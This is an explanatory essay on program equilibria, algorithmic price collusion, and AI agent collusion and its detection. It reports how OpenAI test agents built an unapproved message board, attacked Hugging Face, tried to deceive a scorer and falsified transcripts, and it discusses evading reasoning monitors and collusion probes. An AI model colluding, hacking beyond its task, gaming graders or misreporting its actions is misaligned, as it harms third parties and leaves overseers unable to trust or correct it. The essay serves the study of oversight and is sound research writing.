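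To see whether cheating pays, suppose the hotel group submits some other program, which cooperates with probability *c*. The mill's program then cooperates with probability *m* = ε + (1 − ε)*c*. With the usual payoffs, the hotel gets 3*m* when it defects and 3*m* − 1 when it cooperates, so its average payoff is

3*m* − *c* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*c*

If ε is below 2/3, the hotel's expected payoff rises with *c*, so it does best by always cooperating, which gives it 2. Always defecting gives it 3ε, or 0.3 when ε is 0.1. A higher ε makes the chains shorter but reduces the penalty for defecting. When ε is 0.5, a chain contains two programs on average, and always defecting gives the hotel 1.5.

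The calculation assumes that the hotel's program acts the same way in a simulation as in the real exchange. If it could tell the difference, it could cooperate whenever the mill's program simulated it, then defect in the real exchange and get 3. In the theory it can't tell, because it receives the same input both times, but a real agent with a clock or an internet connection might.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. In the program, each simulation takes the place of an earlier round. He shows how the same substitution can turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for a single encounter.

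The two firms can use different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that if one player submits the simulating program and the other submits a program that looks for proofs, the pair is also a cooperative equilibrium. This is a big improvement on CliqueBot for agents with different owners, who may never have discussed their code.

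With three firms, each program has to simulate two others. If ε is 0.1, each run then starts 1.8 further runs on average, so the process may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, partly address this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which lets every simulation stop at the same depth. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulating programs can't reach every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can.

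### Eight programs and three kinds of equilibrium

These results show that cooperative equilibria exist, but not whether players would reach one. Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when eight different programs play the prisoner's dilemma against each other. The last column of the table shows how each program does against DupocBot when *k* is large enough.

| Program | Rule | Result against DupocBot |
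|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | Always cooperates | Both cooperate |
| DefectBot | Always defects | Both defect |
| TitForTatBot | Simulates the other program against CooperateBot and copies its action | Both cooperate |
| DBot | Simulates the other program against DefectBot and does the opposite | Only DBot cooperates (assumed) |
| OBot | Cooperates only if the other program would cooperate with both CooperateBot and DefectBot | Both defect |
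| EBot | Defects if the other program would cooperate with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if it would cooperate with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors it | Only EBot cooperates (assumed) |
| DupocBot | Cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will | Both cooperate |
| CupodBot | Cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect | Only CupodBot cooperates |

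Running the searches would be impractical, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what each one would find. The proofs are in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but this doesn't matter much because Lean's checker rejects faulty proofs however they were produced.

Even experts can misjudge these encounters. Critch and colleagues gave their readers an exercise, labelled easy, about a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the other program's defection. They said that it cooperates with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues proved that it defects against every opponent once *k* is large enough.

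Players can choose among the eight programs at random, and the resulting equilibria fall into three groups. In the first group, both players always cooperate and get 2 each, and each chooses DupocBot with a probability of at least one in nine. The second group is a single equilibrium in which both players choose among CooperateBot, OBot and EBot, cooperate about 61% of the time and get 1.5 on average. In the third group, both players defect and get 0. If the mill submits DefectBot, the hotel group can't do better than defect, however well its program reads code. Readable code therefore adds better equilibria to the prisoner's dilemma without removing mutual defection.

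Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs with above-average payoffs become more common. They started from 1,000 random mixtures of the eight programs, and every population ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, DupocBot, CooperateBot and TitForTatBot survived together.

The payoffs help explain why defection doesn't last. Suppose a small share *s* of agents uses DupocBot and the rest use DefectBot. A DupocBot gets 0 when it meets a DefectBot and 2 when it meets another DupocBot, for an average of 2*s*. A DefectBot gets 0 from both. DupocBot's share therefore grows from any starting level, although very slowly while it is rare.

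The result is less reassuring for two firms that choose their programs once, because they can't wait for a population to evolve. It also depends on which programs are available. Duclaux and colleagues added two "trolls", each of which cooperates with every program except one, which it recognises by its exact code. One troll cooperates even with DefectBot but defects against DupocBot. With the trolls present, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation, and most of the others were still at full defection when the simulation ended. Programs that can read each other's code can use it to discriminate against a particular design for no good reason, as well as to reward good behaviour.

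Two of the 36 possible pairings remain unsettled, and the table marks them as assumed. One is DupocBot against DBot. DupocBot defects against DefectBot because its search for a proof that DefectBot will cooperate fails. DBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. But to prove this, DupocBot needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols finds nothing. Listing and checking every candidate would prove it, but would take far more than *k* symbols. Whether a short enough proof exists is tied to an unsolved problem in logic, namely how long a proof a system needs to show that it contains no contradiction of up to a given length.

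Duclaux and colleagues assumed in their main results that the proof doesn't fit, so DupocBot defects and takes advantage of DBot. If the proof does fit, the two bots cooperate, and 95.9% of populations reach full cooperation.

The answer matters more for some other programs, such as PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues were interested in PrudentBot because it exploits CooperateBots, whose generosity helps DefectBots survive. Duclaux and colleagues found that two copies of PrudentBot with a limited search cooperate if the proof fits within the limit and defect if it doesn't, but nobody currently knows whether it fits.

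When Duclaux and colleagues let the programs see less than the full code, full cooperation appeared only above a certain level of transparency.

### Language models that write the programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can read and write programs for such games. In the reading test, models received the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time after the experimenters replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

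A rough calculation suggests that 84% could be enough. As before, the hotel does better by cooperating if the mill's agent's probability of cooperating with a cooperator exceeds its probability of cooperating with a cheat by more than one third. If the mill's agent reads the hotel's code correctly with probability *a*, whichever kind of program it is, the difference is *a* − (1 − *a*), or 2*a* − 1, so *a* has to exceed two thirds. However, the people who wrote those 239 strategies were not trying to fool a reader, and someone writing a cheating program would be. A model that reads honest code well may do much worse on code designed to mislead it.

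In the writing test, pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 played matches of ten stages. At each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs played each other for ten rounds, each with access to the other's code. Before writing the next program, each agent could study its opponent's last one and the results so far. The games were the prisoner's dilemma and a more complicated game in which players collect coins on a grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour.

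The experimenters told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the tactics in each program. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones that often wrote code mainly to mislead the other side. The agents told not to deceive or exploit anyone mostly wrote defences. Their losses to the other two types were moderate, and the deceptive agents did not do substantially better than their opponents.

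One deceptive agent wrote a program for the coin game that tried each move, simulated the opponent's reply and chose the move with the best result. But programs generally analysed the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which needs only a record of past moves. The agents still adapted to each other between stages, but much of the cooperation probably came from repetition, which doesn't require readable code. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what models would do in a single encounter, the case program equilibrium was meant to solve.

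Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen if agents with higher payoffs multiplied. In the coin game, the plain payoff maximisers drove out the other two types. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. This seems too strong, since comparing three types of agent can't show that no other program would do better.

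### Threats and early commitments

An equilibrium can be very unfair even when nobody is deceived. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* restates Tennenholtz's theorem that programs can support any achievable payoffs that leave each player better off than punishment would. DiGiovanni and Clifton's commitment devices can do the same.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a side that faces certain defection can still secure 0 by defecting too. Suppose the hotel group submits a program that defects 60% of the time if the mill submits one particular program that always cooperates with it, and defects all the time if the mill submits anything else. If the mill gives in, it gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, which is better than the 0 it gets by refusing, and the hotel group gets 2.6. If the mill's program also defects whenever the hotel group changes its code, neither side can gain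 by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium in which the mill has in effect accepted extortion.

When agents can read each other's code, an agent may also gain by ignoring what the other's code says. In the earlier example of the sheets, the hotel group will pay at most $14 and the mill will accept no less than $9. The hotel group could submit a program that offers $9.50 and refuses any other price, whatever the mill's code says. If the mill's program reads this and chooses the best reply, it accepts, since a profit of 50 cents a sheet is better than nothing. The hotel group gets most of the gain because the mill's program adapts to its fixed offer. But the mill can reason in the same way and submit a program that insists on $13.50. If both firms do this, their commitments are incompatible and there is no sale.

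Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *The Commitment Races Problem* describes this danger. An agent that binds itself early can force others to adapt, so each agent has a reason to commit first, and may do so before it has thought carefully about the consequences. It may even avoid finding out what its counterpart has done, because knowing about a threat would give it a reason to give in.

The mill can defend itself to some extent with a program that rejects unfair offers often enough that the hotel group gains more by making a fair one. Suppose the mill regards $11.50 as fair, which gives each side a gain of $2.50 a sheet. An offer of $9.50 would give the hotel $4.50 if the mill accepted. If the mill's program accepts such offers only half the time, the hotel gets $2.25 on average and would have done better to offer $11.50. This works only if the hotel group knows about the policy before it commits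 itself, so readable code helps here. It also requires the two sides to have similar ideas of what is fair. If each considers the other's fair price unfair, they will often fail to trade.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer offered a partial answer in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. They call such a change safe if it is an improvement however the agents would have played, so the owners don't have to predict the outcome or agree on what is fair.

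Suppose each firm's agent backs up its demands with a threat to sue, and a lawsuit would cost each firm $20,000. Before the talks begin, the owners tell both agents to negotiate exactly as they otherwise would, but to walk away whenever the talks would have ended in a lawsuit. If the agents follow this instruction, every possible outcome is either unchanged or $20,000 better for each firm.

The difficult part is getting the agents to negotiate exactly as before. An agent that knows the lawsuit won't happen may make bolder demands, so it has to treat walking away as if it still cost $20,000. Each owner must also be able to check that the other side's agent has the new instruction. The agents can still fail to agree on a price, which would leave the hotel group without sheets. The method reduces the damage when commitments clash but does nothing to stop agents from rushing into them. An owner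 who expects conflict to do little damage might even build a more aggressive agent.

### Why a neural network is not readable in the same way

DupocBot is only a few lines of code, and each line has a specific effect on its behaviour. A large language model also has source code, but that code mostly describes how to multiply long lists of numbers. The model's behaviour depends on its weights. There may be hundreds of billions of them, and no one has written down what each one does. Two firms could exchange complete copies of their models and still not be able to tell whether either model would honour a contract.

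Nobody knows how to prove that a model of this size will cooperate in a given negotiation, so DupocBot would almost certainly fail to find a proof and defect, even against a model that always kept its word. Critch and colleagues also describe a program that doesn't require the other program to be certain to cooperate. It cooperates with, for example, 95% probability if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with at least that probability, and two copies of it both cooperate at least 90% of the time. But it still needs a proof, and it may be no easier to prove that a neural network will cooperate with a given probability.

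Simulation is more practical, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it without understanding them. The mill would also need the hotel agent's instructions, its record of the conversation and some substitute for the tools it uses. Firms that rent their models couldn't supply the weights. A firm that could supply everything would reveal much more than its intention to pay. The mill could make trial offers to its copy of the agent. If the agent accepts any price up to its ceiling, about eleven offers would be enough to find that ceiling to the nearest cent in a range of $20.

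Duclaux and colleagues hope that interpretability methods will eventually identify the parts of a model's computation that another agent needs to know about. For now, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's approach is easier to carry out. The language model stays opaque, but it writes a short program that makes the decision, and the other side reads the program. The other side also needs some assurance that this program, and not the model, will be in control. That is feasible for a payment, which a computer can release on its own. It is much harder for the quality of the cloth, because people and machines at the mill still have to make the sheets.

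## Collusion and channels nobody approved

Anything that helps two agents trust each other to honor a contract can also help them collude by keeping quiet about each other's misconduct. This is a danger for debate, peer review and other schemes in which one AI system checks another. People use these schemes because they can't read everything themselves. The hotel group's forty purchasing agents, for example, might write more in a day than its managers could read in a month.

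Suppose the hotel group has two reviewing agents that each miss 10% of bad contracts. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of bad contracts get past both, and a third reviewer would cut that to 0.1%. But if the reviewers collude with the purchasing agents, every bad contract gets through, however many reviewers the hotel group adds.

Debate has some protection against collusion because one debater wins exactly what the other loses. Debaters that care only about winning have nothing to gain by cooperating, so neither has a reason to let the other's errors pass. To collude, they would both have to want something else, such as less oversight or the success of other agents like themselves.

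### Drexler's case that collusion is avoidable

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) makes an influential argument that people can prevent collusion among superintelligent oracles, AI systems that answer questions but don't pursue goals of their own. If such systems can't collude, people could use them without trusting any single one, even for work on AI safety. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay adapted from the same report, discusses when even a purely selfish AI would lose by colluding.

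The argument is that a single informer can end a conspiracy. A system trying to collude must first find partners, but any system it approaches may report it. This risk is greater when there are more systems, when they differ more in training, knowledge and role, and when they have less information about each other.

If each of five reviewers has a 30% chance of reporting a dishonest proposal and they decide independently, the chance that none of them reports it is about 17%. With ten reviewers, it is below 3%. If the reviewers are instead copies of one model that always make the same choice, the chance is 70%, however many there are.

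Critics reply that highly capable agents may predict which others would collude without asking them. Debate looks especially vulnerable to collusion, since it has only two participants and both may be copies of one model. Duclaux and colleagues' simulations give Drexler some support, because full cooperation appeared only when the programs could see enough of each other. But agents that work together for days may learn a lot about each other, even if they start with no shared history.

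### Prices that rise without any messages

Agents can also collude without a secret conversation. Suppose two mills each make sheets for $9 and let agents set their prices. Buyers want 1,000 sheets a day and choose the cheaper mill, or split their orders evenly if the prices are the same. To keep things simple, each agent can charge either $11 or $12. The mills' daily profits are:

| | Mill B charges $12 | Mill B charges $11 |
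|---|---|---|
| Mill A charges $12 | $1,500 each | A: $0, B: $2,000 |
| Mill A charges $11 | A: $2,000, B: $0 | $1,000 each |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. On any single day, $11 is the better price whatever the other mill charges.

Now suppose both mills start at $12 and mill B's agent always copies mill A's price from the day before. If mill A cuts its price to $11 and keeps it there, it earns $500 more than before on the first day and $500 less on every later day. After two days it has earned the same as if it had stayed at $12, and from the third day it has earned less. If both agents reason this way, they stay at $12, and buyers pay $1,000 a day more than they would under competition. Each agent has observed only the other's public prices.

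Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by trial and error. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried another at random, and updated its estimates after each round. The programs could not communicate and were not told to collude, yet they typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have earned over competing firms.

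High prices alone could have meant that the programs had failed to learn how to compete, so the economists forced one of them to cut its price. The other cut its price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This looks much more like punishment for the first cut than a failure to learn.

These programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Language models are faster, presumably because they were trained on text about price wars. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) found that GPT-4 agents soon settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went.

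*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) reports similar collusion in simulated financial markets. Learning programs earned more than they would have under competition, and they did so in two ways. Sometimes they punished each other for trading aggressively. In other cases, each program separately learned from bad luck to avoid aggressive trades, which weakened competition without any punishment. A regulator who looked only for punishment would miss the second kind.

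More recent models can do this too. In *CoopEval*'s traveller's dilemma, repeated play and contracts both helped two sellers keep their prices up. *CoopEval* counts this as successful cooperation, but from the customers' point of view it is price fixing. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Agrawal, Teo and colleagues found that simulated sellers were more likely to collude when they could message each other.

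All of these markets were simulations with few sellers. New competitors or buyers who bargain hard could make high prices difficult to sustain, so it is unclear how common such collusion is in real markets. But the experiments show a gap in Drexler's protection. Agents that know almost nothing about each other can still collude if they meet repeatedly and can see what the others did last time.

### The Hugging Face incident

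The best-documented case of collusion among AI agents occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI intended each agent to work in isolation, but the agents exchanged many messages.

However, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how roughly 1,200 of the agents found an improvised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Around 700 of these agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They estimate that about 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to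 release and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An agent stuck on an impossible task started the board by asking for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

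About ten hours after the board began, a second agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. The first agent passed on its notes, and the second became the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced 30 randomly chosen agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents took on assignments and delegated parts of them to others.

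The agents also developed rules for working together. They appointed owners for shared resources, asked each other to hold off and vetoed each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 agents had published keys by the end of 13 July. Within days, they had arrived at much the same solution as A2A's signed agent cards, although at least one agent acted on a signature without checking it.

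The agents often coordinated poorly. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when nobody answered. Others overwrote each other's work. Wijk and colleagues nevertheless believe the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done even with much more time. When one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during that period joined the attack.

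### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to work out the answer to any task, so they did not need to steal the answers. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would examine their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer, and hoped that data on Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

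Wijk and colleagues had a language model classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these classifications carefully.

OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), gives more weight to the search for answers, describing agents looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the incident. The two explanations overlap, because a record of an earlier attempt could have helped an agent find a solution or understand the scorer. In any case, the agents were wrong about the scorer. The version OpenAI used did not check how they had obtained their answers, so they could have passed without attacking anyone.

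### Agents that gave up their own runs

Some of the group's experiments could crash an agent's run or ruin its chance of passing. The coordinator assigned recruiters to find agents that had nearly used up their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer got permission to proceed only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part, then tried to put it off for two hours. It went ahead after a third agent told it that its score was already lost and that the results would save hundreds of others. Several volunteers' runs ended early.

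The agents may have given up little by making these sacrifices. Many volunteers had already seen an improperly obtained answer and believed that the scorer would disqualify them for it. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 10% chance of passing, and that its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. By volunteering, it gives up an expected 0.1 passes for itself and adds an expected 3 passes for the others. It will volunteer if it values another agent's success at more than one thirtieth of its own.

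Many agents shared discoveries that could not help them, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of agents trying to benefit from others' work without contributing. One exception was an agent that had proposed a risky experiment but removed its own version of it minutes before submitting its answer, because it thought the risk to its score was too high.

This weakens the argument that debaters have no reason to collude. If two debaters care even slightly about each other's success, or about a project they share, a strictly competitive scoring rule no longer describes everything they want.

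OpenAI trains models to work with other agents through an approved tool, and believes that this habit, rather than concern for peers, carried over to situations where the tool was unavailable. During one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply. OpenAI measured this afterwards from the agents' written reasoning. If agents are supposed to check each other, a trained habit of helping would do as much damage as concern for peers.

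### Refusals, and the lack of any warning

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One acknowledged this and continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. In another case that OpenAI describes, an agent reasoned that it should not cause unauthorised harm to a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead.

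A few agents did refuse. Wijk and colleagues found one that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials. A third asked the group for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when another agent vetoed it as social engineering (manipulating a person into giving access). OpenAI also reports that some agents left the board because they considered the hacking unethical, and that some took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data.

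No agent alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it and didn't look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead.

Drexler's argument depends on potential informers, but none of the 1,200 agents here alerted anyone. If each had independently had a 1% chance of doing so, the chance of no alerts would have been about 6 in a million. Either each agent's chance was much lower than 1%, or the agents tended to make the same choice, as copies of one model often do.

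But the incident is not a fair test of his proposal, because nearly all the agents ran on the same model and had similar tasks. They worked together for days and could read what others had done, and nobody had given them a reward or an obvious route for reporting misconduct. A group of different models with separate roles and a working hotline might have behaved differently. The incident does show that such conditions need active protection, since OpenAI had planned for its agents to know nothing about each other and some of them ended that isolation within a day.

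### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. Their seven agreed questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or what happened after 13 July. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and it let them publish only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

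The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, misrepresented at some point what an agent had done. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the investigators used different logs.

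There was far too much material for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. Agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught the model making mistakes and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The figure of 1,200 agents is fairly reliable because a simple text search can identify which agents used the board. The figure of 700 attackers and the findings about motives depend much more on the model's judgement.

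Finally, all of the agents belonged to OpenAI, and having that much in common may have made collusion easier. It also made the incident easier to investigate, because one company could stop the agents and hand over all the transcripts. If the hotel's agent and the mill's agent colluded, an investigator would need records from both firms, and perhaps from the developers of both models.

### Posts on a public wiki

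A separate group of outside researchers has published preliminary evidence of another case. collusion.wiki describes about 18,000 posts on a little-used German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents apparently had to answer a series of timed questions by searching the web. Many had the same questions, so they exchanged answers and tried to find out which questions would come next. They were supposed to be able to read the internet but not write to it.

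The researchers saw only what the agents posted, not their reasoning or instructions. They attribute the posts to OpenAI partly because 98.5% of the roughly 17,000 edits they examined came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and partly because visitors from addresses registered to OpenAI appeared the day before the activity dropped. This evidence is suggestive but indirect. The researchers believe these agents were different from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

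### What removing a channel can prevent

OpenAI had already unintentionally removed one message board before the attack. Agents had been leaving each other notes since May, during training. In early July, their activity caused an outage in the internal service they were using, and OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage did not realise how significant the messages were. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to communicate.

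The erasure deleted the agents' messages but did not change the research model, which OpenAI notes had trained while the earlier board existed. The agents also still shared a service, and many still had impossible tasks, which gave them a reason to look for help. They did not depend on one discovery either, since Wijk and colleagues found that other agents had set up a different, less popular board about five hours before the main one.

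Still, cutting off communication can help a lot if it lasts. Suppose an attack requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has an independent 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone has a one in a million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,200 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.12%. If the agents can pool their discoveries, they will almost certainly have all three. Removing the channel also stops agents from dividing up work, passing on stolen credentials or urging each other to continue.

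Blocking communication between agents does not stop them from colluding through prices they can all see, or stop copies of one model from making the same choice independently. It is also impractical in ordinary commerce, because a hotel's agent and a mill's agent have to communicate to make a deal. Their owners can only decide which messages to allow and who reads them.

Reading the messages would probably have helped here. OpenAI had monitors that examine agents' written reasoning but was not running them on these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is the company's own estimate, made with hindsight, but it is plausible because the agents often discussed their plans openly. Other agents might conceal their plans, since language models can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. A monitor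 could then miss the collusion even with the full transcript, though signs of it might still appear in the models' activations.

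## Reading the internal states of several models at once

A transcript monitor is a person or program that looks for misconduct in the text agents write. This text may include the messages agents send each other, the reasoning a model writes for itself before it acts, or both.

### What text can reveal

Messages may contain very little evidence of collusion. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) had groups of three to eight agents discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between two options. Some agents had secret instructions to steer the group towards the option the evidence did not support. In 57% of 1,000 attempts, no colluder argued for that option in public before the vote.

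Mohsin and Rahman then built a program that received every agent's public position in every round. They set its threshold so that 1% of discussions without collusion would raise an alarm, and it caught only 5% of the attempts at collusion. They call this an upper bound for monitors that read the public record, which seems too strong. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model that read the full conversation caught 25%, presumably because it picked up on tone or wording as well as positions.

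Their agents did not write out any reasoning. Written reasoning is often more revealing than messages, as it was in the Hugging Face attack. A model that has to work through a long plan usually needs to write parts of it down, but a developer can't assume that models will always need to. Gizmodo cites a 2025 paper by several OpenAI researchers and others that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

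Monitoring a model's written reasoning has since become less reliable for at least one important model, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company as reporting a "substantial decrease" compared with earlier models. Monitorability here means how much incriminating information the written reasoning contains when the model misbehaves. OpenAI tested it both with and without an incentive for the model to evade monitoring, according to system card passages quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*.

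OpenAI's safety overview concludes that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The company found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also found Astra less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. Forkast reports that a measure of the model's control over its written reasoning rose from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra. If that figure is right, Astra could hide a plan more easily, given a reason to.

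Astra also uses a looped architecture, which passes activations through the same layers several times before the model writes a token, so more of the work can happen without any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and extending it until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

Written reasoning is therefore still good evidence against an agent that doesn't try to hide what it is doing. But colluding agents have a reason to hide it, so finding nothing suspicious in their reasoning is only weak evidence that they aren't colluding. This is the main argument for looking at the models' activations as well.

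### From activations to a score

Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, trained probes (small classifiers that read a model's activations) to recognise colluding agents. They ran discussions in which they knew which agents were colluding, and recorded each agent's activations at the last token of its public messages. Because a language model's activations at any token depend on all the preceding text, these recordings can carry information about the agent's whole context, including its private instructions.

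Real models compute thousands of numbers per token at every layer, but suppose a model computed only two. The experimenters standardise each number by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that 0 is typical and 2 is unusually high. They then fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate colluders from honest agents, and scale the weight vector to length one. Suppose the resulting weights are 0.6 and 0.8. An agent with standardised activations of 2 and 1 gets a score of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, while an agent with −0.5 and 0.5 gets 0.1, so the first agent looks more like the colluders in the training data.

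Rose and colleagues did this separately for five layers in the middle of each model and averaged the results. As a check, they trained another probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it did little better than guessing. They also compared the logistic regression with five other kinds of probe, including small neural networks. On tasks unlike the training data, the logistic regression did best for two of the four models and second best for a third. A more flexible classifier can learn more about the training discussions, but much of what it learns may not apply to other discussions.

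### From one agent to an unknown group

The hotel group's auditor usually wouldn't know which agents are colluding or how many, though a single score might be enough if the auditor suspected one particular agent. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 possible groups of two or more, because the 2ⁿ subsets include the empty one and *n* with a single member. Five agents can form 26 such groups, and twenty can form 1,048,555.

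A computer can handle these numbers, because the most suspicious group of any given size consists of the agents with the highest scores. The harder problem is that honest agents can score highly by chance. Suppose their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To limit false alarms to 1% of honest groups of four, an auditor has to set the threshold for the highest score at about 2.81. The same threshold would raise a false alarm for 4.9% of honest groups of twenty, because a larger group has more agents that could exceed it by chance.

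Rose and colleagues build their tests on the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the observed scores are if a certain group colludes, divided by how probable they are if nobody does. Suppose colluders' scores follow the same bell curve but vary around 2 instead of 0. An agent with score *s* then has a ratio of

exp(2*s* − 2)

which is about 55 for a score of 3, about 20 for a score of 2.5 and about 0.14 for a score of 0. If the scores are independent, the ratio for a group is the product of its members' ratios.

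Statisticians have known since 1933 that the best way to test between two precisely specified possibilities is to raise an alarm when the likelihood ratio is high enough. No other test with the same false-alarm rate catches more true cases. But "somebody is colluding" covers every possible group and every possible strength of signal, so the auditor also needs a way to combine the likelihood ratios for all these possibilities.

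One method uses the highest ratio of any group, which statisticians call the generalised likelihood ratio. Another averages the ratios of all groups. Suppose four agents score 3, 2.5, 0 and 0. The highest ratio is about 1,100, for the group made up of the first two agents, and the average over all eleven possible groups is about 130. Neither method is always better, and each has its own threshold, so the larger number doesn't mean stronger evidence.

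Rose and colleagues tested five ways to turn the agents' data into a single number for the group:

- Peak Suspicion is the highest score of any agent.
- Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the others, for groups of four with two suspected colluders.
- Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the spread and the average of the scores as well as the Deception Split.
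- Sorted Concatenation is a classifier that uses the agents' full activations, arranged from the highest score to the lowest.
- Activation Alignment measures how similar the agents' activations are to each other, without using the scores.

They prove that Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are generalised likelihood ratio tests if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Peak Suspicion assumes that one colluder stands out, and Deception Split assumes that two do.

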